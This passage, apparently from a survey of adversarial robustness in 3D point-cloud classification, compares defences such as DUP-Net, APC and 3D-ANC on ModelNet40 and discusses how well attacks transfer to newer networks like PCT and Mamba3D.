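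These accuracies probably overstate how well the defences would work against an informed attacker. In the same tests, DUP-Net kept 84.5% accuracy under PGD on PointNet, and adversarial training kept 85.8%. Sun and colleagues' PGD attacks reduced both to below 20%. Differences in training could explain part of the gap for adversarial training, but the attacks can't have been equally strong. APC's corrective network also passes gradients, so an attacker with a copy of it could include it when searching for an attack, as Sun and colleagues did with DUP-Net's upsampler.

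Other recent work changes the classifier itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *3D-ANC* that attacks succeed easily because the features of different classes overlap, even for clean objects. They replace the last layer with one fixed direction per class, with equal angles between every pair. For 40 classes, this angle is about 91.5 degrees, the largest that all pairs can share. Training then pushes each object's features towards the direction of its class.

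ModelNet40 makes this difficult because it has about 900 chairs but fewer than 90 bowls, and some classes, such as desks and tables, have nearly the same shape. 3D-ANC therefore lets the whole set of directions rotate during training and adds a loss that separates similar classes. It raised DGCNN's accuracy under attack from 27.2% to 80.9%, compared with 46.9% for the best competing defence in the paper. In *APC*, IF-Defense alone averages 81.4% on DGCNN, so the two papers' figures can't be combined into one ranking. *Beyond Defenses* (2026) also aims to make the classifier itself robust, by adding a penalty during training.

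Newer architectures are also vulnerable. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, the shape-invariant attack cut undefended PCT's accuracy from 90.0% to 41.1%, using clouds built on PointNet. The accuracy of DGCNN, an older network, fell to 51.0%. Tang and colleagues report that their medial-axis attack, with clouds built on DGCNN, also transfers well to PCT, Point Transformer and Mamba3D, a network that processes points as a sequence. An attacker with the newer network's own gradients would probably do more damage than the transferred clouds used in both tests. Neither the eight networks in the benchmark nor the three in *APC* include a large pretrained 3D model, so their results may not apply to such models.
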